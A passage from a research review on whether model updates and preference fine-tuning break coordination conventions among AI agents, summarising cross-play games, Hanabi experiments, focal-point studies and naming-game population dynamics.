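This is better than 5 only if $p$ is above 0.75. Since the two possible codes are equally good, $p$ should be about one half with an unknown partner, so Alice should remove the wall. Hu and colleagues earlier posed a similar problem with ten levers, where two players score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine because it pays more, and then they rarely match a stranger, who can single out only the tenth.

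In Cat & Dog, pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, for example, interpreted the light differently. Gemini described a guaranteed 5 as "very safe" but tried for 10, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, so turning the light on should mean cat. GPT-5.2 treated the light as an active warning, meaning dog, and did not consider declining to guess.

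Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs that play the game. Each program contains instructions for both roles, so it can play with a copy of itself, another program by the same model, or a program by a different model. The table gives average scores in Cat & Dog.

| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
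|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Every model could write a pair of players that coordinated with each other. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose nearly the same code each time, whereas Claude's programs often used conflicting ones. The middle column rests on only three pairs of programs per model, so its exact values are unreliable, but it shows that using one model throughout a system does not guarantee one convention. All five models averaged less than a quarter of the safe score with programs by other models.

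Agents also failed to coordinate when their programs had different conventions about who goes first. In the Narrow Tunnel game, two agents start at opposite ends and must swap places, but only one at a time can pass through the middle. In a program written by Claude Opus 4.5, the agent travelling right waits, while in one written by GPT-5.2, that agent goes first. If Claude's program controls the agent travelling right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both wait. If they swap ends, both try to enter. Hayler and colleagues point to a 2024 video in which two robotaxis from the same company, Waymo, hesitated at a narrow passage because they behaved the same way, each trying to yield to the other.

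The lamp game is much simpler than most joint work, so Hayler and colleagues also ran a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to show GPT-5.2 that a newly drawn red 1 was playable. The hint also marked a yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played one. Many human players follow a rule that hints should mark only cards that will be useful, and GPT-5.2 treated the hint as following this rule. It played the older of the two cards, the yellow 1, which lost the team's only life and left it with a score of 0.

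### Copies, new labels and new releases

A model that knows its partner is a copy has a good reason to use the lamp, because if it has a consistent idea of the natural code, both copies will use that code and earn 10. Hayler and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the same model was playing both roles. With that sentence, GPT-5.2 as Alice removed the wall in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and nearly always turned the lamp on instead.

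The model turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not tell which one Alice had seen. He would guess right half the time, for an average reward of 0. This may be because each trial shows Alice only one animal. When shown a cat, the model can conclude that "on" naturally means cat, and when shown a dog, that it means dog. Grok 4.1 Fast behaved this way even without the extra sentence. Playing against copies of itself, it averaged −0.75, and 53% of its games ended with a reward of 0 or less, close to the rate expected from blind guessing.

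So an old version's score with copies of itself is not always a high baseline for judging an update. Before asking whether fine-tuning broke a convention, a developer needs to know that the agents had one. Agents that play together repeatedly are more likely to have one. In a ten-round game with the same payoffs, where players can learn from earlier rounds, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100 and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. Removing the wall every time would have earned 50.

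Small changes in wording also altered the models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had almost always made this safe choice in the original game but did so less often with the colored lights. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point instead, and translating the game into German strengthened this tendency. Translation can also change the results of the alphabetical rules that models tend to use. "Cat" comes before "dog", but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so agents that read the same game in different languages could apply the same rule and get opposite codes.

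Behaviour also changed between releases. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6% to 11%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, and used the lamp in nearly all the others. Google's models seem to have moved in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro consistently signalled with the lamp, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its recorded games as Alice, which is possible only if it removed the wall every time.

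This evidence resembles an update more closely than a conflict between Google's and OpenAI's models does, but it still does not test preference fine-tuning. Successive releases can differ in many ways, and Hayler and colleagues did not pair GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Behaviour can also change without new weights. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall with low reasoning effort, but did so in 74% of trials with high effort.

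The two changes would affect an old partner differently. An update that leads Alice to remove the wall lowers the score of a pair with a shared code by only 5 points a round, because Bob no longer needs the code. The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol poses a different risk, because the newer model relies on a code where the older one usually didn't use one. An update can therefore make a team more dependent on conventions as well as break existing ones.

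### When models find the same focal point

Separately trained agents can still make matching choices if they settle on the same focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of an option that stands out to everyone involved. Two people who must each name a number from 1 to 100, and win only if they name the same one, often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any other number would work as well if both chose it. Whether different models can coordinate this way depends on how far the same options stand out to each of them.

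Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 language models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$, the index is

$$\mathrm{CI}=\sum_j\frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised score, which is about 1 when players choose at random. For example, if six of ten players agree on one of five options and the other four each choose a different one, the index is 0.33 and the normalised score is 1.67. (This requires at least four other options, as there are here.)

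When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but people caught up when the instruction was to coordinate. The models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where many good focal points depended on shared culture and the models tended to choose central options instead. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to at least the human level.

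More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. When allowed to reason for longer, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so the first option could be different for another player. Models from the same family agreed substantially more often than models from different families.

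Hayler and colleagues found that focal points worked best when the labels suggested only one order. In a game they call Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. B guarantees 8 points with a sensible partner. A and C can signal the two cards and earn 10, but only if the partner knows which letter goes with which card. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 because they almost all paired A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores labels could have earned only 8. The order is less obvious when the labels are a lamp's states and animals. Some programs matched "on" with "cat" as the first item in each pair, while others read off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "off" with "cat".

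A focal point can also compete with a better option. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the only code that always earns 10 is A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs used it and others followed the alphabet, and the average score between models fell to 6.48. In another game, players could match on the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or on a lever marked with a big red arrow. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it, but Gemini 3 Pro's programs chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the arrow in all six runs.

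### From different models to two versions of one

Pairing Gemini with GPT is a harsher test than pairing two checkpoints of one model, which share most of their training. Two results suggest that a shared background helps: models agree better within families, and the published Hanabi agent scored much higher with agents from other seeds than with people. A fine-tuned model should usually be even closer to its predecessor than two Hanabi agents from different seeds are to each other, since it starts from the predecessor's weights instead of new random ones.

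Even closely related agents can fail to coordinate, however. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote clashing programs without any change to its weights, and GPT-5.2 could not signal reliably to itself. The cross-play results therefore support the first premise for tasks like these and show that an update could seriously harm coordination, but they do not measure how often an update causes such a mismatch. Measuring that requires comparing checkpoints that differ only in the training step, with the old and new ones paired in both roles.

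## What happened to coordination after fine-tuning

The second premise is that fine-tuning changes an agent's behaviour where its team relies on a convention. A direct test would let a group of agents settle on a convention, preference-tune some of them for an unrelated reason, and return them to their unchanged partners. No published experiment appears to have done this. Each existing study has some of these elements, such as an established convention, a preference-tuned model, or an unchanged partner, but none has all of them.

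*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) studies a related question, how agents' separate preferences combine, but does not test whether an earlier convention survives fine-tuning. The experiment uses three agents made from one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and trains one towards helpfulness, one towards complexity and one towards verbosity, using human annotators' scores. As a side effect, all three agents came to prefer longer answers. In one version, the preference change they shared correlated at 0.53 with the difference in length between two answers, although the helpfulness agent's own reward was almost unrelated to length (0.02). The paper attributes this to a model using the same weights for every prompt. A preference for longer answers could displace a terse coordination signal such as "DONE".

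In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), three learning agents developed a shared set of signals, and the group returned to near-perfect communication after a fourth agent joined. But the fourth agent was a newcomer, not a retrained member with old habits. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) tests whether mixed groups of models from different families agree on labels, but it keeps every model's weights fixed.

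### Old partners in Hanabi

The experiment closest in structure is an older one with game-playing agents. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, built a pool of more than 100 agents that had learned Hanabi through self-play by various methods. They trained one agent from the pool with five fixed partners in turn and kept testing it with all five, so it played with its first partner again after training with others.

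Let $a_{i,j}$ be the agent's score with partner $j$ just after training with partner $i$. Once the agent has trained with the last of $T$ partners, its forgetting is

$$F_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T}a_{l,j}-a_{T,j}\Big),$$

which is the agent's best earlier score with each old partner minus its present score, averaged over the old partners. The table converts the results into Hanabi points, out of 25. Adam and SGD are two standard rules for adjusting a network's weights, and replay means mixing stored games with earlier partners into each new round of training.

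| How the agent trained | Final average score with the five partners | Points lost with old partners |
|---|---|---|
| One partner after another, Adam | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| One after another with replay, Adam | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| One after another, SGD | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| One after another with replay, SGD | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| All five partners together, Adam | 17.5 | 0 |

In the top row, further training wiped out most of what the agent had learned about its old partners. The agent's reward was the game score, which depended entirely on coordination, as the rewards in the berry game did. But the score depended only on coordination with the current partner, so training did not penalise the agent for becoming unintelligible to the previous one. A reward that includes coordination protects a convention only if it covers the partners who use that convention.

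The choice of update rule mattered as much as replay did. Agents trained with SGD forgot less, but partly because they adapted more slowly to each new partner. The damage was partly reversible. When the agent in the top row could make a few practice updates with a partner before each test, its average rose from 9.8 to 13.0.

Training with several partners had a benefit that self-play scores did not show. One agent trained with replay fell from about 23.9 to 20.9 points when playing with a copy of itself, but rose from about 8.2 to 16.3 with 20 unfamiliar agents.

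The experiment shows that ordinary further training can erase a working arrangement with a partner that has not changed. However, the 15-point loss does not predict how much language models would lose. Nekoei and colleagues deliberately chose partners that played badly with one another, so each new partner demanded a large change of strategy. The agent in the top row also had no penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour, whereas preference fine-tuning usually has one.

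### Seven model families before and after training

Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints from seven model families. They studied the kind of training at issue here, but not the kind of pairing. The last of the three training stages was preference or reward training, which used DPO for four of the checkpoints and reinforcement learning from human feedback for two. The seventh, DeepSeekMath, was trained with GRPO, another reinforcement-learning method, so it isn't clearly a case of preference fine-tuning.

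Copies of one checkpoint played each game for 200 rounds. Their prompts gave the chance of another round as 99% and showed either the last two rounds or the last forty. With the longer history, cooperation fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the pretrained models, 8.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.9 points after preference or reward training.

Most of the added decline was present before preference training began. Supervised fine-tuning deepened the drop by 6.9 points, and a 95% interval calculated from the means and spreads that Liu and colleagues report barely excludes zero. The later training deepened it by another 2.8 points, with an interval from about −6.9 to +1.2, where negative values mean a deeper drop. The direction of this later change varied between families. DPO made the decline in the OLMo-3 family 4.6 points smaller, while reinforcement learning on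 human feedback made the decline in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 8.8 points larger. Seven families are too few to settle whether preference training has a typical effect of its own on how models use history.

Later updates can also undo the effects of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through four further stages of reinforcement learning. The first, which rewarded following explicit instructions, raised cooperation across five games from 38.6% to 53.1% with the long history. Cooperation then stayed between 52% and 54% through training on mathematics, programming and code repair. A developer who had compared only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the temporary drop in cooperation.

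Testing only single decisions would also have missed some changes. In a public-goods game, where players decide whether to pay into a shared pot, the final checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more often than the supervised ones in a single decision, but no longer contributed more often over 200 rounds with the long history. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, the final checkpoints volunteered 2.7 points more often than the supervised ones in single decisions but 7.3 points less often in repeated play.

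Most of these games are social dilemmas, so they measure cooperation more than coordination. The Volunteer's Dilemma also contains a real coordination problem, but its cooperation rate is a poor measure of how well players solve it. The best outcome is for exactly one of the three players to volunteer, which they could arrange by taking turns. With the long history, the average cooperation rate fell from 76% in the pretrained models to 40% in the final checkpoints. If each player volunteers independently 40% of the time, nobody volunteers in about 22% of rounds. If they take turns, each volunteers a third of the time and every round has exactly one volunteer. The fall could therefore mean worse coordination or less duplicated effort.

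Liu and colleagues replaced every player at once when they changed the training stage, so no game mixed checkpoints from different stages. They partly made up for this by giving two checkpoints identical records of past games, some played by supervised checkpoints and some by the final ones. When the prompt described a continuing game, seeing these records lowered contributions to the shared pot by 16 points in the supervised checkpoints and 22 points in the final ones. When the prompt called it the last round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points. The results were too uncertain to show whether the records changed the gap between the two stages, but this setup resembles an ordinary deployment, in which an updated model inherits notes from its predecessor's work.

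### A game that needs partners

The game closest to pure coordination is Assurance. Three players each decide whether to join a project or take a sure 3 points. If enough players join, which means two in some versions and all three in others, everyone who joined gets $3(1+\lambda)$ points, where $\lambda$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.4. If too few join, those who did get nothing. Joining is the better choice when the chance that enough others join is above

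$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

The figure is 71% for the largest bonus and 95% for the smallest. The choice resembles Alice's choice between the lamp and the wall. The table gives each family's rate of joining with the long history, averaged over the four values of $\lambda$.

| Model family | Later training | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
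| OLMo-3 | DPO | 96% | 75% | 68% |
| SmolLM2 | DPO | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| Mistral/Zephyr | DPO | 73% | 76% | 82% |
| Llama/Tülu-3 | DPO | 99% | 80% | 74% |
| InternLM2 | Human feedback | 41% | 67% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Human feedback | 100% | 60% | 69% |
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO | 99% | 82% | 75% |
| **Average** | | **87%** | **76%** | **78%** |

On average, preference or reward training raised joining by 1.6 points over the supervised checkpoints, but the effect ranged from a fall of 7 points to a rise of nearly 13. Joining rose in four families and fell in three. If preference training generally weakened coordination, joining should have fallen consistently in this comparison, and it did not. Supervised fine-tuning did lower the average, mainly because five pretrained models had joined almost every time.

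Those high starting rates may not all reflect coordination. Pretrained SmolLM2 chose the cooperative option more than 99% of the time in all five games with identical roles and two choices, whatever the payoffs, which looks more like a fixed response than coordination. Pretrained Nemotron-Cascade contributed about 16% of the time in the public-goods game and about 1% in a donation game, but almost always joined in Assurance. Its rate in Assurance fell to 60% after supervised training, the clearest loss of coordination in the study.

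The runs behind that average also differed widely. At the smallest bonus, the supervised Nemotron-Cascade checkpoint had a standard deviation of 35 points across five runs, compared with 0.1 for its pretrained predecessor. Such a spread would arise if groups could settle on either joining or staying out, depending on chance events in the early rounds.

Supervised training strengthened the effect of a long history in four of the other games, but in Assurance the pretrained models reacted more strongly than the supervised ones. The final checkpoints still showed a larger decline in Assurance than either earlier stage.

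Even Assurance is not a convention in the full sense. Joining is better for everyone when it succeeds, so joining and staying out are not equally good alternatives. A player who stays out gets 3 points regardless and has no reason to care whether the others do too, so staying out fails Lewis's fourth condition. Assurance can test whether training makes agents more hesitant to rely on one another, but not whether an update would swap "on means cat" for "on means dog".

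### Tuned agents among untuned partners

Nath and colleagues did keep the partners the same in their group tasks. They trained an assistant, built on Meta's Llama 3 8B model, to interrupt a group at useful moments and get it to reconsider its reasoning. They then placed the assistant in groups simulated by copies of GPT-4o-mini that had received none of this training. In the card task, the group had to choose the fewest cards to turn over to test a logical rule. In the Weights Task, three participants used a balance to work out the weights of coloured blocks. Each version of the assistant took part in 50 ten-turn dialogues per task.

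They compared six training methods. Two train the assistant to imitate good examples, one using single interventions and the other using whole successful dialogues. Three others are DPO, its relative IPO, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning on a learned reward. The sixth, the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF), is the team's own earlier method. Like DPO, it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected interventions, but it compares each pair with and without a description of what the group disagrees about. In a second condition, the researchers told the partners to acknowledge the assistant's suggestions without acting on them.

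| Training method | Card task solved, ordinary partners | Card task solved, resistant partners | Facts agreed in Weights Task, ordinary partners | Share of facts wrong | Facts agreed in Weights Task, resistant partners | Share of facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of single interventions | 35.5% | 28.3% | 4.3 | 12.4% | 3.9 | 9.9% |
| Imitation of dialogues | 36.9% | 47.4% | 5.2 | 9.4% | 4.2 | 6.5% |
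| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 3.8 | 7.0% | 5.2 | 13.4% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 5.7 | 16.6% | 5.8 | 8.4% |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 3.8 | 14.0% | 4.2 | 6.2% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 5.1 | 7.1% | 8.3 | 7.8% |

In the Weights Task with ordinary partners, groups helped by the DPO assistant had the largest common ground, the set of claims everyone accepted. They also had the highest error rate, more than twice that of the FAAF groups. This pattern would worry a team that measures coordination by agreement, since its members could readily agree on something false.

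The pattern is less robust than it first appears. After Nath and colleagues discounted for errors, the DPO groups still had slightly more common ground than the FAAF groups (4.9 facts against 4.6). With resistant partners, the FAAF groups agreed on far more facts than the DPO groups, and the two error rates were nearly the same. The DPO assistant's performance also didn't collapse when partners ignored its advice, even though the theorem says it loses its guarantee of being optimal when others modify its actions. Its groups solved the card task slightly more often, although their average score with partial credit fell from 83% to 79%.

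The experiment compares training methods but does not include the Llama model from before this training, so it cannot measure how an update changed an existing team. In the nearest comparison, preference training looks helpful, since groups trained with DPO solved more card problems with both kinds of partner than groups trained to imitate single interventions. Hua and colleagues also found that preference training improved communication with an untuned partner. In both cases, however, the researchers chose training pairs that rewarded useful behaviour in a conversation with others, so neither result carries over to training that rewards a pleasant tone or a tidy layout.

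Common ground also differs from a convention. If a group agrees that the green block weighs 20 grams, weighing the block can prove that belief wrong, but no such test exists for a file name or a lamp code. An assistant could therefore become better at correcting a group's beliefs while becoming harder for an old partner to understand.

### From one release to the next

Users of commercial models often get an update as a new release, which may differ from the old one in size, data and every stage of training. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Willingness to cooperate ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination rates varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation equal to 6% of the mean.

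Cooperation also fell across generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Gemini Flash models, from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in version 2.5 and 56.8% in version 3. The full OpenAI series ends with GPT-5 Nano at 1.5%, but Nano is a smaller kind of model, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Model size therefore accounts for some of the apparent change between generations.

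The steady coordination rates are only weak evidence against the idea that new training routinely breaks coordination. Players in most of these games saw the full history of about ten rounds, so they had time to adjust to an unfamiliar partner. Matching pennies, one of the six games in the coordination category, is a contest in which one player wins when the choices match and the other wins when they differ. Two models can also have identical coordination rates while following incompatible conventions, and this part of the study paired the nine most advanced models only with fixed strategies, never with each other.

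Affonso suggests that models learn strategic competence from the pretraining text they have in common, while each company's later training shapes how cooperative they are. That would fit the data, but comparing finished products is not enough to identify which training step is responsible. The same limit applies to the lamp game, where the newer GPT-5.6 Sol relied on a code far more often than GPT-5.2.

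A change in which options a model treats as natural may affect conventions more than a change in how generous it is. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) argue for a general shift away from human-like behavior. If that shift extends to focal points, post-trained models could become worse at guessing which option a person would pick. The effect on coordination with other models is less clear, because two versions could both move away from human habits and still choose alike, or stay equally close to those habits and choose differently. Liu and colleagues also point out that aligned models predict human choices better in some single decisions and first rounds.

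### Changing the instructions instead of the weights

A developer can also change an agent's behaviour by editing its prompt. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) varied how many agents in a group had an edited prompt, which few other studies do. The experiments put ten agents in a simulated residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. None, some or all of the agents received an extra instruction to refuse harmful acts, protect vulnerable people and hold to ethical reasoning under pressure. The agents could not tell which others had the instruction. Every agent kept the same weights because the experiments used prompting rather than training.

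The outcome measure was a "collective pathology index", which rose when agents produced more private monologue and sexual content and fell when they produced more protective speech. In 150 simulations, giving the instruction to more agents lowered the index sharply in English but raised it in Japanese. In an expansion to 16 languages, the instruction had the intended protective effect in eight and either no effect or a harmful one in the other eight.

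These numbers come from keyword counts, and the agents had no joint task. The methods section is also inconsistent about whether the instruction was always in English or in each group's language, which makes the difference between languages harder to interpret. The study is therefore weak evidence about conventions, but it is relevant because the same change to individual agents had opposite effects on groups, depending on their language. When Fukui repeated the test with three model families, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model.

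## How populations of language models keep or lose a convention

The third premise is that an agent's partners do not adapt before a mismatch does harm. Researchers have tested adaptation in groups of language models by letting a convention form and then disturbing it. In the groups described here, every agent runs the same model, and nobody retrains it during the experiment. The results show how a whole group responds to a disturbance, but any conclusion about preference fine-tuning is an inference from them.

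### The naming game, step by step

In the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, a program picks two of 24 agents at random. Each agent's prompt contains the rules, a list of ten letters in shuffled order, and a record of its own choice, its partner's choice, and its score in each of its last five meetings. Both agents choose a letter at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. The program then adds the result to both records and picks another pair.

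The prompt describes a game between two players, without mentioning a group or that the partner keeps changing. Agents earn nothing extra when the whole group agrees. Even so, groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single letter by about round 15, while groups running the older Llama 2 took longer. If a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the team's later papers, each agent had been in about 30 meetings by round 15. Agents usually repeat a letter that matched and drop one that didn't, so a letter that gets slightly ahead matches more often and pulls further ahead. Groups of 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds.

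### Groups with a favourite that no single agent has

Some letters became the convention more often than others, so the letters were not interchangeable. Ashery and colleagues studied why in a version with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

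The bias appeared at an agent's third meeting. Agents that had failed to match twice, playing M and then Q while their partners played the opposite, chose M next 84.8% of the time. Agents with the reverse history, Q and then M, chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. The two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Because of the difference, agents play M slightly more often, so they match on M more often and repeat it. Ashery and colleagues call the resulting group preference a collective bias.

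Interaction can also strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already have. Flint, Aiello and colleagues tested four models on eleven pairs of words in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his" when tested alone, but groups running Microsoft's Phi-4 or Alibaba's QwQ-32B favoured "her", while groups running GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 favoured "his". Two versions of one model could likewise make the same first choices when tested alone but lead their groups to different conventions.

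### How large a minority can overturn a convention

To test how firmly a group holds a convention, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always play the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that makes the whole group switch. Below that size, the group ends up with a mixture of the two letters.

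| Model | Group size | Groups that chose M from empty memories | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 40 of 40 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 40 of 40 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 26 of 40 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 36 of 40 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

In three of the four models, the letter that groups tended to choose was also harder to displace. The share of a group needed to displace a letter ranged from 2% to a majority of 67%, whereas a similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Differences in set-up may explain part of this range. The critical-mass tests with Llama 3 used larger groups, a memory of three meetings instead of five, and only three runs per condition.

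The zero in the table means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. They switched to M almost at once, even though every agent remembered only successful matches on Q. The model's responses at the third meeting suggest how this could happen. After two matches on Q, an agent played M 1.1% of the time, while after two matches on M, it played Q 0.1% of the time. Slips toward M also spread more easily. An agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner playing M switched to M 93.6% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the reverse switch. Agents in the full game remember five meetings, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not fully account for the switch.

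The critical mass also depends on which alternative the minority promotes. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured it for every pairing of eight emotion words. In groups running a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, a minority of 3% could move the group from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. Groups also spontaneously gave up one word for another, and no number of committed agents could bring them back to the first. A developer therefore cannot describe a convention as robust in general, because a group might keep its file name when an update favours one alternative but lose it when an update favours another.

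### What makes a consensus stable

The work on group size includes a mathematical account of these results. With two words and a memory of up to five meetings, an agent's memory can be in 1,365 states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would produce each word. They could simulate the game from these probabilities alone, which let them study groups far too large to run with live models. In the cases they checked, the simulations closely matched groups of live models.

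In a very large group, it is enough to track the share of agents in each memory state. Let $x_k$ be the share in state $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting an agent in state $j$. The equation, which Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) derive in a preprint of the same paper, is

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j-x_k.$$

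The sum accounts for agents that enter a state after a meeting, and the last term accounts for agents that leave it. Physicists call this a mean-field equation because it replaces particular partners with the average partner. A consensus can last in this equation only if the model always repeats a word that fills its memory. Even then, the consensus is stable only if small disturbances die out.

A simpler case shows what this requires. Suppose that agents remember only their last meeting, always repeat a word that matched, and have all settled on word A. Then one agent plays B by accident. The mismatch leaves two agents who remember it, one that played A and saw B, and one that played B and saw A. Let $s$ be the probability that the agent that played A chooses B next, and $t$ the probability that the agent that played B chooses B again. Their next partners will almost certainly play A, so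 each B causes a new mismatch. On average, one mismatch therefore causes

$$s+t$$

more. If this number is below 1, the disturbance dies out and the group stays with A. If it is above 1, mismatches multiply. For a group that has settled on B, the same reasoning gives $2-(s+t)$, so a change that makes A unstable makes B stable.

With a longer memory, consensus can be stable on both words or on neither. Flint and colleagues calculated whether a small departure from each consensus would shrink or grow, and found that stability depended partly on the model. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, consensus on either word was stable in all eleven pairs. For Llama 3.1, this was true of only two pairs, and with "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable and large groups never settled.

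The equation also explains why larger groups are more predictable. In a small group, a word that succeeds by chance in the first few meetings can fill most agents' memories before any bias has much effect. In a large group, chance averages out, and the model's responses determine the result. The share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When both words are stable, the starting mix can still affect the outcome, so a large group that has already settled on the less favoured word may keep it.

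### What an update could do to a settled group

The equation suggests how an update could break a convention that every agent has in its memory, by changing how the model responds to that memory.

In the simple case with a memory of one meeting, suppose that $s$ is 0.90 and $t$ is 0.05 before the update. Each mismatch causes 0.95 more on average, so one accidental B leads to about 20 mismatches, including the first, before the disturbance ends. Now suppose that fine-tuning shifts the model slightly toward B, raising both probabilities by 0.05. Each mismatch then causes 1.05 more on average, and in a very large group, one accidental B has a 53% chance of starting a spread that does not die out. All the agents have the same update and still repeat any word that matched, so a test that showed them only records of successful matches would detect no difference between the old model and the new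 one.

These probabilities are invented, but there is evidence that training can change a model's responses to memory by much more than 5 percentage points. Ashery and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with its pretrained base model. The table gives the responses for the two names in each test, with the lower figure first.

| What the agent remembers | Response | Pretrained model | Instruction-tuned model |
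|---|---|---|---|
| One match | Repeats the name | 47% and 69% | 99.0% and 99.7% |
| One mismatch | Switches to its partner's name | 29% and 59% | 95.1% and 99.5% |
| Two matches on the same name | Repeats the name | 61% and 78% | 98.9% and 99.9% |

Ashery and colleagues made this comparison to test whether fine-tuning causes collective bias. They concluded that it could not be solely responsible, because the pretrained model was also biased by its second meeting. In their figures, the pretrained model is also much less likely than the fine-tuned one to repeat a name that has worked. The comparison covers all the training between the two versions, so it cannot isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. The researchers also used random strings instead of letters for the pretrained model and ran it in a compressed form. Still, the large difference suggests that training can strengthen a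 group's hold on a convention as well as weaken it.

Developers can also change a model's responses without retraining it. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their version of the game, one agent proposes a word, and the listener answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents discard all their other words, and after a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it is new. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a yes to a word already on the list, and $\phi$ the probability of a yes to a new one. When only two words remain, the theory predicts that the group moves towards agreement if

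$$3\pi-2\phi-1>0.$$

A higher temperature slowed agreement in groups running a small Llama 3.1 model, mainly because listeners more often accepted new words and discarded their old ones. Groups running Microsoft's Phi-3 instead agreed sooner at higher temperatures, and at the lowest temperature they still had about seven competing words after 90,000 meetings. Temperature had little effect on groups running Mistral's model.

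Even the layout of a prompt can affect whether a group of models forms a convention. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with twelve open-weight models. Groups running a small Phi-3 model formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described each agent's persona in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table. The persona's content also mattered. Groups running the small Llama 3.1 model never formed a convention with a plain persona but always did with a self-interested one.

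### How quickly a convention can re-form

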